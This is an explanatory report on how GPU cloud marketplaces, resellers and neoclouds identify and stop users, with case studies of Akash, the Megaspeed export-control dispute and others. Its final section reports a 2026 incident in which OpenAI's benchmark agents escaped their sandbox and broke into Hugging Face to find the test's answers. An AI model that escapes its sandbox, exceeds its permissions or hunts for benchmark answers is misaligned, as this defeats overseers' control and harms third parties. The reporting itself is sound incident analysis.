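Validators can delay a wallet's messages or keep them off the chain. They take turns proposing blocks, and a block counts once validators with more than two thirds of the voting power approve it. A single validator that leaves out a wallet's messages delays them by a few seconds. A group with more than a third of the voting power could keep them out by rejecting every block that contained them. Even this would not stop a job that is already running, since the container is on a provider's machine and the escrow keeps paying. The job would end only when the escrow ran out of money, and another depositor could add more.

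Token holders can vote to change the network's rules, so they could in principle adopt software that rejects a wallet or closes a lease, but not quickly. The most recent large vote, on moving the AKT token to another blockchain, Solana, ran from October 26 to November 2, 2026, and 97.3% approved, according to *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026). That vote took a week, while a job can change providers in two minutes. After a vote to block a wallet, someone would still have to write and install the software. The wallet's owner could also watch the vote and move to a new wallet before voting ended.

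Such a vote took place in 2022, when the token holders of Juno, a blockchain built with the same toolkit as Akash, voted to confiscate most of one investor's coins, which they believed he had obtained by gaming a giveaway. No comparable action against a wallet or a job on Akash is widely known. Providers have wanted to remove jobs, as shown by a script from 2023 or earlier that lets them search their leases for unwanted container software and close those leases automatically.

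Akash's move to Solana could change who holds these powers. So far it covers only the token. Moving the marketplace needs a separate proposal, which has no date yet, and the plan calls for a provider test of at least six weeks and a 14-day rehearsal first. If the marketplace moves, Akash's own validators will no longer process its leases. Solana programs can have an upgrade key, whose holder can replace the code. If the marketplace keeps one, the person or committee holding it could block a wallet much faster than a vote of all token holders could, and police could ask them to do so.

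### Vouching for providers, filtering jobs

Akash's public list of enhancement proposals, or AEPs, contains two that bear on who may use the network and for what.

AEP-9, Akash Network's *Trusted Providers* (2020), took effect in February 2021. It lets an accreditor, a third party that tenants trust, publish a signed list of providers and facts about them. A tenant who names that accreditor in an order receives bids only from providers on the list. The stated reason is that a network open to anyone with a valid key has trouble "filtering out bad actors", but the proposal filters only providers. As on Vast.ai, the checks protect the paying side, and the proposal gives providers no way to ask for tenants whom somebody has vouched for.

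*Provider Content Moderation* (AEP-38; Murty, 2024) would give providers some choice over which jobs they run. It proposes tools that compare a job with a community database of known offensive applications, organized by region, which each provider could adapt to its own policy. Murty filed the proposal in December 2024 and last changed it in July 2025. It is still a draft, and its estimated completion date, December 31, 2026, is less than four weeks away.

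The script that providers already use shows how hard this would be to do well. The manifest arrives after the lease, so unless Akash changes that order, a filter can only end a job, not decline to bid on it. A tenant can also easily evade a filter that recognizes software by name, by repackaging the same program under another name. Such a filter would catch people who don't try to hide, which would help somewhat against common nuisances such as well-known scam kits. A tenant whose job one provider filters out can look for another that doesn't filter. That tenant may also learn why the job ended, because Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024), completed in June 2026, covers displaying the reason for a closure.

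### Confidential computing: a job the owner cannot read

Ordinarily a provider can look inside a container on its own machine, as a Vast.ai host can. Confidential computing prevents this by creating a trusted execution environment, in which the processor encrypts the job's memory with keys that the machine's administrator cannot obtain. Akash introduced confidential computing in 2026, and *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, by Akash co-founder Osuri, explains how it works there.

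If a tenant adds one line to the order, only providers with suitable Intel or AMD processors can bid. The container runs in its own small virtual machine, and if the tenant asks for a GPU, the traffic between the processor and the GPU is also encrypted. Osuri argues for this on commercial grounds, saying that a hospital network cannot put patient records on a stranger's machine based on the stranger's reputation.

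The protection has gaps, several of which Osuri acknowledges. A tenant who requests a protected environment needs remote attestation to prove they got one. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about what it is running and somebody checks the signature. Akash had not yet built this into its normal process. On Hopper, an older generation of Nvidia data center GPUs, the direct links between GPUs carry unencrypted data, which affects models too large for one GPU.

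An investigation loses considerable evidence, but not all of it. The provider can no longer read the job's files or memory. It also loses some indirect evidence, because the protected mode switches off the GPU's performance counters to stop them leaking information. The provider can still measure electricity use and observe the job's network traffic. It can see, for example, that a container is sending thousands of connection attempts to a company in Lyon.

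The manifest may also reveal what a tenant is running. Osuri's demonstration uses Ollama, a program that runs language models, and its order file names both Ollama and the exact model to download. If the provider receives this information as it does for ordinary jobs, it knows which model is running but not the questions and answers. A tenant could avoid this by using a neutral-looking container that downloads its real contents later.

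Osuri does not discuss stopping a job, but confidential computing does not prevent it. The provider's software still decides whether the virtual machine gets any processor time, and the provider can delete the virtual machine, close the bid, or cut the network or power. But if the provider copied the job's memory before stopping it, the copy would be unreadable. The provider would have only outside signs to act on, such as a complaint and a traffic log, and could not check whether the complaint was right.

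### io.net and Chutes

Other networks that pay machine owners in tokens are less decentralized than Akash in ways that affect who can identify users and stop jobs. io.net pays owners in its own token on Solana, but a company of the same name runs the website where customers order machines and the software that assigns them. The company can suspend an account and stop a job, much as Vast.ai can. Its ability to identify a customer depends on its sign-up and payment records.

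Bittensor is a blockchain that hosts many separate markets, called subnets. In each one, machine operators called miners do some kind of work, and validators score it to set the miners' pay in tokens. Chutes, subnet 64, runs AI models on miners' GPUs. In 2025 its developer, Rayon Labs, ran the service that received customers' requests and passed them to the miners, so it could refuse an account or withdraw a model. A miner that dropped a model had little effect, because the requests could go to another miner. Accounts could pay in Bittensor's token, so Rayon Labs could block a user without necessarily knowing who they were.

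Whether somebody can stop a job on such a network therefore depends on who runs the software that customers log in to, not on the token. On Akash, the Console's operator runs it for customers who pay by card, while customers with a wallet run it on their own computers.

### The argument over permissionless access

Advocates call a network permissionless if nobody has to approve its users. Moore says the aim is to "democratize" computing, so that anyone in the world can rent or offer a machine, with "no gatekeepers". Everybody sees every bid, so competitors know the market price and nobody can shut them out. Akash's developers treat the wallet route as a defining feature of the network. They kept it when they split the Console, even though it accounted for less than 15% of spending on the site, because removing it would have suggested a retreat from their principles.

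The practical case for Akash is that gatekeepers make mistakes, as Railway accused Google Cloud of doing. An Akash tenant whose provider closes a lease by mistake can be running elsewhere in two minutes. People without a bank card, or in countries that payment companies avoid, can use the network on the same terms as everyone else.

Supporters of customer checks reply that the same two minutes are available to a scammer. The victims of an attack have agreed to none of this, and on Akash they may find that no party ever knew the attacker's name. The transparency that advocates cite doesn't help victims much, because the public record shows prices and wallet addresses. Most of the Console's paying customers also don't seem to mind giving an email address and a card. An advocate could fairly answer that a right of exit matters most to the few who need it, and that its value doesn't depend on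 how many people use it.

The disagreement is partly about size. Akash has a few hundred GPUs and, like Vast.ai, is more likely to be used for hacking and scams than for training a frontier model. At that scale, it is reasonable to tolerate some unidentified users in exchange for a market that no single company can shut down. The same rules would be much harder to defend on a network of a hundred thousand GPUs.

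AEP-9 suggests a compromise in which an accreditor checks a tenant's identity in private and publishes only a signed note that it has done so for a given wallet. Providers could then choose to bid only on orders from such wallets, and an investigator with a court order would know whom to ask for the name. Tenants without a note could still rent from other providers, which keeps the network open but means that an attacker needs to find only one provider that accepts unverified wallets.

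## Neoclouds, brokers and startups that resell rented GPUs

Akash and Vast.ai are small compared with the market for GPUs rented under ordinary contracts. The neocloud market passed $25 billion in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group figures that Haranas and Martin (2026) cite in *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*. One sales firm they interviewed has customers who want 300, 500 or 1,000 GPUs at a time, so a single order can exceed the total number of GPUs on Akash.

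These chains can hide a user without anyone intending it. A company adds a layer when it leases the machines it rents out instead of buying them, or when it leases too many and sublets the extras to recover some of its money.

### Startups that lease GPUs and sell what runs on them

Inference startups run trained AI models for customers, including models that customers upload in a container. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported in November 2026 that many of these startups own no chips and resell computing capacity they lease from cloud firms.

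The startup then has the reseller's role in the generic chain. It holds the only list of accounts and can cut off any one of them.

A cloud firm's ban on reselling generally doesn't cover an inference startup that serves its own customers. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, forbids customers to transfer its services to third parties without written consent, but its agreement lets them distribute a "Customer Product", meaning something they build on Nebius. Similarly, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, includes serving OpenAI's own customers in OpenAI's ordinary business operations. An inference startup on such terms is selling a product, so it doesn't need permission for each customer.

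Some of these startups have begun to buy chips because they can't lease enough. On those chips, the same company owns the machine and has the user's account.

### Surplus capacity and the brokers who place it

AI developers often lease GPUs for two or three years, and their needs change during that time. In early December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described brokers' accounts of AI startups that had leased too much capacity and were quietly looking for a way out. One broker said a well-known startup had started reselling capacity to other firms, although its main business brings in tens of millions of dollars a month (McKay, 2026, *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*). A server broker expected developers to rent out their GPUs whenever they weren't training a new model. If that becomes normal, a machine could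 have a different user every few months under the same lease.

The evidence is thin because it comes from a few brokers, who earn money on such deals, and includes no volumes. McKay also notes that indexes of GPU rental prices have held fairly steady, which suggests that capacity is poorly allocated more than oversupplied. But those indexes mostly cover neoclouds, not the largest providers.

How the developer passes the machines on affects whether an investigator can identify the user from the owner's records. If the developer assigns the lease, the new user signs with the owner and the owner's records stay correct. If it sublets, the owner's contract and invoices still name the developer, and the broker who introduced the parties may be the only outsider who knows the names of both the developer and the new user.

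GPU owners usually require customers to get permission before subletting. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) bar customers from renting or leasing out the services they receive, and mention a separate reseller program for companies that CoreWeave authorizes. OpenAI needs CoreWeave's consent to sublet, and so does Meta, which has its own version of CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*. These restrictions give the owner a legal claim against a tenant who breaks them, but no way to detect the breach. When brokers say that startups sublet "quietly", they may mean only that the startups don't want investors to learn that they rented too much. But if a startup also hides the sublease from the owner and police ask who used the GPUs, the owner will unknowingly name the startup instead of the subtenant.

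GPU time can be resold without losing the record of who holds it. San Francisco Compute runs a marketplace for blocks of GPU time, and its *Terms of Service* (2025) let a buyer with prior authorization resell the unused part of a block on the same marketplace, so the new buyer needs an account there too. Customers may not share logins, and every person who uses a company's account must fill in an application. The marketplace therefore has a record of each successive holder, but it gives no warranty that customers are who they claim to be.

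### Channel partners

Neoclouds also sell through channel partners, companies that already supply businesses with computers and software and now also offer GPUs. Chris Campbell of World Wide Technology, one such partner, told Haranas and Martin that renting a thousand of Nvidia's B300 chips at $5 an hour each for a year comes to roughly $45 million, and that a 5% cut of that is "a couple million dollars".

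A GPU cloud that sells through a partner can still know who the customer is. On Nebius's partner listings, the customer contracts with the partner for the partner's own services, and Nebius bills the customer separately for the infrastructure. Nebius therefore has the customer's account and payment details, and the partner can identify the customer too. But Nebius also sells through TD Synnex, a distributor that offers the GPUs to resellers, who offer them to their own clients. This puts two companies between Nebius and the client, so whether Nebius learns the client's name depends on what the contracts require those companies to report.

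GMI Cloud, another neocloud, does require resellers to name their customers in its published *Reseller Agreement*. The reseller registers each prospective sale by giving the end customer's full legal name, and if GMI Cloud approves, it offers a preferred price for thirty days. GMI Cloud can also ask for end customers' account details and audit the reseller's records.

The motive for registration is commercial, since it keeps two resellers from claiming the same customer. GMI Cloud's agreement covers resale to end customers that GMI Cloud has approved, but it also applies the standard price to unregistered sales. A reseller may therefore be able to withhold a customer's name by giving up a discount. Registration also suits a reseller with ten corporate clients much better than one with a thousand people who sign up online.

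### Matching services that hide the parties

Nvidia runs a website called Compute MatchMake that connects organizations looking for GPUs with providers that have them. It deliberately keeps the two sides anonymous while they choose each other, so that they choose on technical specifications and not on reputation or relationships. Nvidia's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* set out the sequence:

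1. Both sides register with a business email address and give Nvidia the name of the user and the organization.
2. The customer browses offers that show the hardware, the region and the available capacity, without the provider's name.
3. The customer sends a reservation request to one or more providers, who can't see who sent it.
4. When a provider formally accepts, the site reveals each party's identity to the other.
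5. The two negotiate a contract, and then have to tell Nvidia that it exists, how much capacity it covers, when it starts and how long it runs.

Until then, users promise not to try to identify the other party. Nvidia promises not to know which users have matched until someone reports a contract, but it has the registration details of everyone on the site.

Accepting a request on Nvidia's site doesn't create a contract, so a provider learns the customer's name while it can still check them and decline. An Akash provider, by contrast, learns what a job is only after the lease exists, and may never learn whose it is. But a provider on Nvidia's site can't screen out a customer before showing interest. If several providers accept the same request, all of them learn who the customer is, although only the first to sign a contract gets the business.

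Nvidia has little power over these rentals. It isn't a party to the contract, and although it can close a user's account on the site, that doesn't affect a machine the user has already rented. Its record of contracts could help an investigator if the parties reported the deal as they should, but the customer listed may be a reseller.

Concealment can last longer in private marketplaces. Hydra Host, a broker, offers GPUs from many data centers through a platform called Brokkr. When SemiAnalysis tested it, Nanos, Nishball and Patel (*Hydra Host*) found that a good deal of the information needed to identify the exact provider was missing. Available machines included some in Vietnam, India and Japan. As with Vast.ai, the renter knows the country and the hardware but little about whose machine it is. Anyone who needs the provider's help urgently first has to get its name from Hydra Host.

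### Clauses on resale, disclosure and suspension

Contracts vary widely in what a neocloud can do once it suspects that something is wrong, even between customers of the same neocloud.

| Agreement | May the customer rent the capacity on? | How could the neocloud learn who the real user is? | When can it suspend for misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI Cloud, for resellers | Yes, to approved end customers | Registration, reports on request, audits | Immediately, for all or part of the service, with reasonable efforts to notify |
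| Nebius, standard | Only with written consent | The customer must supply logs and cooperate after a security incident | On reasonable suspicion, while it investigates |
| CoreWeave, public terms | No, outside its reseller program | It may read customers' information to investigate violations | Immediately, for reserved capacity |
| CoreWeave with Meta | Only with written approval | It may access information to investigate credible security risks | At its discretion, to protect its own or its suppliers' systems |
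| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Only by mutual agreement | It may access data only under legal compulsion | Misuse is not a ground |

Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave may interrupt service to comply with a court or law enforcement order that expressly requires the interruption, or with a binding demand from a regulator that oversees CoreWeave. It may also interrupt service for unpaid bills, agreed maintenance and events beyond its control. It must notify OpenAI at once, help OpenAI challenge a court order if OpenAI wishes, and resume as soon as reasonably possible. If OpenAI or one of its users breaks the law on the machines, CoreWeave can't end the contract on that ground, but it can claim the cost of third-party lawsuits from OpenAI, without the usual cap on damages. OpenAI must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to suspend the offending user within a reasonable time.

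OpenAI has reason to want such terms, since a mistaken suspension could interrupt a training run on thousands of GPUs. The uncapped liability also gives OpenAI a strong financial reason to police its own users. Neither the terms nor the liability helps a victim who has no court order and needs an attack stopped within hours. Meta's terms leave CoreWeave freer to act, but the clause protects the systems of CoreWeave and its suppliers, so it may not cover an attack on an unrelated company.

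Nebius has no fixed notice period before a suspension, and it can suspend a customer based on a third party's complaint that the customer's content is illegal. It can also demand documents that confirm a customer's registration details, and may suspend a customer who doesn't send them within five days. After suspending a customer for breaking the rules, Nebius normally keeps their data for sixty days, but it may delete the data sooner if it ends the contract. An investigator should therefore ask Nebius to suspend the account rather than terminate it.

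Some neoclouds try to bind people who use their service through a customer. GMI Cloud requires its resellers to get each end customer to promise not to upload malware, break the law or use the service while under US sanctions. Nebius requires any third party who manages the service for a customer to accept its agreement. These terms make it easier for a neocloud to justify cutting somebody off, but they don't give it the identities of the people who agreed to them.

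### What remains to the owner of a bare-metal server

CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI covers bare metal, which puts technical as well as contractual limits on what the owner can do. Because the tenant installs the operating system, the owner has no login on the running machine and can't list its containers, read a job's name or stop a single program.

The owner still has access to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside each server that lets an administrator turn the server on or off remotely. The owner may also run the switches that connect the server to the network, which allow a somewhat more targeted response than cutting the power. If a server is attacking a company in Lyon, the owner can block traffic from that server to the company's addresses without interrupting the server's other programs. This works only if the owner knows the target, and it is useless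 against an attacker with many targets.

OpenAI's contract also restricts what CoreWeave may measure. CoreWeave can collect statistics such as uptime, capacity utilization and security events, but they must not be enough to reveal OpenAI's data. It must also apply a zero-retention policy to data on the machines. The owner of a server under these terms will probably know little more than that it is busy.

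### A chain of five parties

Suppose a neocloud leases 125 bare-metal servers with eight GPUs each to an AI developer on the terms that OpenAI got. The developer finishes a training run and no longer needs 25 of them. A broker finds a startup that wants them and, like Nvidia's site, keeps both companies' names secret until the developer accepts. With the owner's consent, the developer sublets the 25 servers, also as bare metal, to the startup, which sells containers online. The startup installs its own control plane and signs up 200 customers, eight to a server, each with an email address and a payment card. One of them uses a container to break into other companies' computers.

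| Party | Whose identity it has on record | The least it can stop | Customers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The developer, and the startup if the developer named it when asking for consent | One server, if the contract allows | 8 |
| Developer | The startup | One server, by asking the owner | 8 |
| Broker | The developer and the startup | Nothing | 0 |
| Startup | 200 account holders | One container | 1 |
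| End user | Itself | Its own job | 1 |

Only the startup has a record that leads to the end user, and only it can stop the job without harming its other customers.

The victim's complaint will probably reach the owner first, because the IP address is registered in the owner's name. The owner can't simply tell the victim who the tenant is, since the lease's existence is confidential, but it can forward the complaint. Under OpenAI's terms, a notice CoreWeave emails counts as received 24 hours later. If the sublease has the same clause, 48 hours can pass before the startup has formally received notice, although someone who reads the email promptly may stop the container within minutes.

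If the startup doesn't respond, the next best option is to switch off one server, but seven innocent customers would lose their work. The owner couldn't do this on its own initiative, but its agreement with OpenAI allows suspension at the customer's request. The developer can therefore ask the owner to switch off the server, and neither needs to go to court. That requires two companies to act for the benefit of a third, and the developer may owe the startup a refund.

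If the developer had kept the control plane and sold containers to the startup instead of whole servers, it could stop the offending container itself. GMI Cloud is in roughly this position with its resellers, because their customers work in GMI Cloud's own environment and it can suspend part of the service. The startup would have less freedom in building its product, and that freedom is one reason such companies ask for bare metal.

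### Large contracts and the first tenant

Neoclouds often know who their customers are. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, which CoreWeave filed publicly with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives OpenAI's legal name and San Francisco address and is signed by both chief executives, Sam Altman and Michael Intrator. OpenAI must also warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay at any time in the next four months. Smaller deals involve some checking too. GMI Cloud requires resellers to arrange a line of credit for each order, and CoreWeave's public terms require a bank transfer for any invoice of $20,000 or more, so a bank will have identified the payer.

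An owner about to commit tens of millions of dollars' worth of machines to one customer wants to know who will pay, so it can name that first tenant within minutes. Identifying the user may become difficult only if the tenant sublets the machines, and even then not always. For example, McKay mentions that SpaceX's AI unit recently passed excess capacity to Anthropic, and both are easy to identify.

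Credit checks establish that a company can pay, but a company with plenty of money may still be renting for somebody else. That suspicion is behind the dispute over Megaspeed, an offshore operator. The checks also become less thorough further down the chain. In the invented chain, the owner would have carefully investigated the developer's finances, the developer would probably have asked the startup for a deposit, and the startup would have asked its customers for a card number.

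An owner with the right to refuse a sublease could, with little effort, require the tenant to supply the subtenant's legal name and a phone number, staffed at night, for someone who can stop a single container. One call would then replace the 48 hours of forwarded notices. The condition would not reach a tenant who sublets in secret, or an inference startup that sells a product and so never has to ask for consent.

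## Megaspeed: an offshore operator and its disputed end users

Megaspeed International is a Singapore neocloud that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, installed much of it in Malaysia and rented it out. US officials have been trying for more than two years to find out whom it bought the hardware for. US rules bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China without a license, and officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up there. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that US exporters may not supply without a license, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

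### How Megaspeed obtained its chips

Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road split off its overseas business in Singapore and renamed it. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) traced 7Road's ownership partly to the Chinese central government and several local ones. Without the split, Megaspeed would have been a Chinese subsidiary and could not legally have bought the chips it did. Nvidia looked into Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that its parent was outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

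Nvidia sells most of its data center GPUs through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware explains, so it often has no direct contract with the company that uses them. Megaspeed got most of its GPUs from Aivres, a server seller in California. According to the corporate data firm WireScreen, Aivres is the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the US put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Nvidia would have needed a license to sell to Inspur, but legal experts told The New York Times that it could sell freely to Aivres because Aivres is a US company.

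Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. One shipment in June 2024 contained servers worth $25.4 million. The address on the shipping papers was a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign on it.

Estimates of the total depend on the period and the subsidiaries counted. The New York Times, working from Malaysian import records, found nearly $2 billion in that one year. Bloomberg, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), counted at least $4.6 billion and 136,000 GPUs from 2023 to November 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) gives more than $4.8 billion over two years. The source of Megaspeed's money is not publicly known.

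The machines went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. By far the largest site was in Malaysia and belonged to Bridge Data Centres, which is owned by the investment firm Bain Capital and is one of Asia's biggest data center operators. Bridge had set aside 68.4 megawatts of capacity for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

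### Who knew what, and when

Singapore and the United States each published a chronology in November 2026. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs released *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) first, and the US Department of Justice released *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) five days later.

| Date | Event | Who knew what | Source |
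|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aivres ships servers to Speedmatrix | Aivres knows the buyer and the delivery address; Nvidia regards Megaspeed as Singaporean | The New York Times |
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation | The US suspects that chips are being diverted | US Department of Justice |
| September 2024 | A US official visits a Malaysian data center and finds Nvidia machines still in boxes | The US reportedly tells Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia about its concerns | The New York Times |
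| February 2025 | Singapore starts investigating Megaspeed and other companies over possible false declarations | Singapore comes to know that the servers went to Malaysia, but not whether they stayed there | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
| May 2025 | US investigators ask Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | Nvidia knows of the US inquiry, if it did not already | US Department of Justice |
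| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US agents inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive | Nvidia, Singapore and the US all know, but the public does not | US Department of Justice |
| October 2025 | The press reports the US investigation | Nvidia says its own visits found no diversion | The New York Times |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg compares imports with machines on site | Nvidia has catalogued about 86,000 of 136,000 GPUs | Epoch AI |
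| February 2026 | Bridge tells its lenders that another tenant has taken Megaspeed's capacity | Bridge gives the lenders no reason | Free Malaysia Today |
| November 2026 | The US confirms a criminal investigation and adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | Neither government has published a list of users | Bot Mutiny |

Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that US officials raised their concerns about Megaspeed with Singapore in September 2024, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of US interest in the company from the inspection on June 24, 2025. US officials may have spoken to a different agency, or about suspicious shipments in general, but this is a guess. If the ministry is right, Singapore investigated Megaspeed for four months without knowing that the US was doing the same. Its minister said in March 2025 that the police had acted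 on a tip-off and that the US had made no request.

In July 2025 Singapore's police asked US officials to help them get information from Supermicro, a US server maker that had cooperated only a little. They repeated the request several times, but sixteen months later the ministry said it had still received limited help. Supermicro's records may concern other companies in the same investigation, because Epoch AI understands that Megaspeed's suppliers were Aivres and Nvidia. Either way, the police needed records from the country where the servers were made and the country where they ended up, and a company in Singapore could supply neither.

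Malaysia has published much less. By March 2025 it was reportedly tracking Nvidia chips under US pressure (Lim, 2025, *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*), and in July it announced permits for exporting or transferring them. These measures would help it notice a server leaving the country.

Stopping further sales was much faster than any of this. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list within about a month of the US request for records, and trade records showed that deliveries had ended by late July. Nvidia kept the listing quiet. When reporters asked in October why Megaspeed had not ordered anything for months, Nvidia confirmed the lack of orders but gave no reason. The listing did not affect the machines Megaspeed already had.

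### What is established and what is alleged

The purchases, the two investigations and Nvidia's decision to stop selling are well established, but the claim that chips went to China is an allegation. The main public evidence for it is the gap of about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of those imported, between Bloomberg's import figure and Nvidia's count. Some of the missing GPUs could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia's staff did not visit. Epoch AI includes the 50,000 in its tally of alleged smuggling, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

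The boxed machines that the US official found in 2024 are similarly ambiguous. Some smugglers show inspectors their hardware and ship it on afterward, but any buyer of thousands of servers has some in boxes for a while. The officials did not have conclusive evidence, according to The New York Times, and the Entity List decision did not require any. The Commerce Department based it on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that one had occurred. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11, 2026. By July, Singapore had charged four companies over server purchases, but not Megaspeed. Its police also found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over the declarations, though they warned her for giving them information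 she knew to be inaccurate. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported that the investigation of the company continues.

Megaspeed's ownership is also in dispute. Its registered owner is a shell company belonging to a Singaporean businessman. In *The Megaspeed Mystery*, Cheong and Lim (2025) tried to trace him through his investment company, but its address was a co-working space that had no record of the company. C4ADS (2026), a research group that analyzes trade and corporate records, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Nvidia concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, which could be true of the registered owners without establishing who funds and controls Megaspeed.

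Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export rules. In November 2026 it said it had also cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Nvidia said in October 2025 that several visits had found no sign of diversion and that Megaspeed ran a small commercial cloud, a description that is hard to reconcile with billions of dollars of hardware.

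### Why counting machines does not identify users

The evidence about who used the machines comes almost entirely from journalists and analysts. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *MegaSpeed*, name the Chinese technology company Alibaba as the primary customer, although they could not access the service to test it. Thairath Online's summary of Bloomberg's investigation also lists Alibaba among the key clients. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office told The New York Times that most of its clients were Chinese.

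None of this would show that Megaspeed broke the law. US rules at the time generally let Chinese companies rent AI chips for use outside China, though that permission wouldn't have covered a Chinese company that had Megaspeed buy chips on its behalf. The Entity List additions include Apex Enterprise Solutions, which press reports identify as an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, but that doesn't address who rented Megaspeed's machines.

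It made sense for inspectors to count the chips because the legal question was mostly about where they were. A count shows which machines were at an address on a given day. But an engineer in Hangzhou can log in to a server in Johor without a visitor to the building seeing any difference. Nor does a count show how many users there were, since the machines still in boxes had none and one running server can have dozens. If the law firm's census accounts for every GPU, it will answer the smuggling accusation, but it won't show who has been using them. A chip that reported its own location wouldn't show this either.

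To identify users, an investigator would need Megaspeed's customer contracts, its payment records, the addresses customers logged in from, and the control plane's list of which account had which server. A willing company could probably hand over a customer list in a day. US investigators have not publicly named the users after more than two years, partly because their investigation was mainly about something else, and they may know more than they have published. Even a complete list would show only account holders. If Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, passed rented capacity on to its own customers, only Alibaba would know who they were.

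Megaspeed could presumably stop a single customer's job if it ran its own control plane. Bridge could only cut off the whole tenant, and by February 2026, about eight months after the US inspection, it had replaced Megaspeed with Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company. Bridge has not said whether the investigation was the reason. Replacing Megaspeed is the most drastic step anyone is known to have taken at a site, but it left unclear where the servers had gone and may have made the chips harder to find. The Entity List doesn't stop machines that are already running, though it could make US spare parts for them harder to get.

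### INF Tech and ByteDance: shorter chains

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was using Nvidia servers at Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company. Aivres, which also supplied Megaspeed, bought the chips from Nvidia and sold the servers to Indosat, which rented them to INF Tech. Only the rental matters for a running job, because Nvidia and Aivres gave up control of the hardware when they sold it.

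Indosat could therefore name its customer from a single contract, and it could halt INF Tech's work on the servers it had rented to the company by switching them off. It could stop a single job only if it operated the control plane. If it rented out bare-metal servers, only INF Tech could stop a single job. INF Tech would also be the only party able to identify the users if it offered its models to customers of its own.

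ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. It planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a provider called Aolani Cloud, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The Decoder notes that the chips stay in Malaysia and ByteDance uses their computing power there. A physical inspection could therefore find every chip in place even though a Chinese company was using them all. A US rule on remote access addressed this kind of arrangement in November 2026.

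## AI agents as the user: the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, the user at the end of the chain was a group of AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out its own steps. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards for the test. The agents escaped their isolated environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the benchmark's answers.

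### From the break-in to a name

| Time (UTC, 2026) | Event | What the two companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert shows agents probing OpenAI's research network | OpenAI traces it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | Neither company has noticed |
| July 9, 08:30 | Agents first run code in a container on Modal, a cloud platform | Neither has noticed |
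| July 11, 04:38 | Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face's production systems | Neither has noticed |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder | Hugging Face doesn't know whose agents they are |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, having told law enforcement | The model behind the agents is still unknown |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data are affected | OpenAI doesn't connect the attack with its own tests |
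| July 19, 12:03 | An alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs | Still no link |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials | Both learn that they are investigating the same attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly names its own models | The public knows |

Most of these times come from OpenAI's August technical report. The date Hugging Face cut access comes from Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's own timeline. Dubach also puts the first command with full administrator rights in an outside container at 04:01 on July 9, several hours before the time OpenAI gives for the first code there. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face to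 July 16, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. Neither difference affects the order of events.

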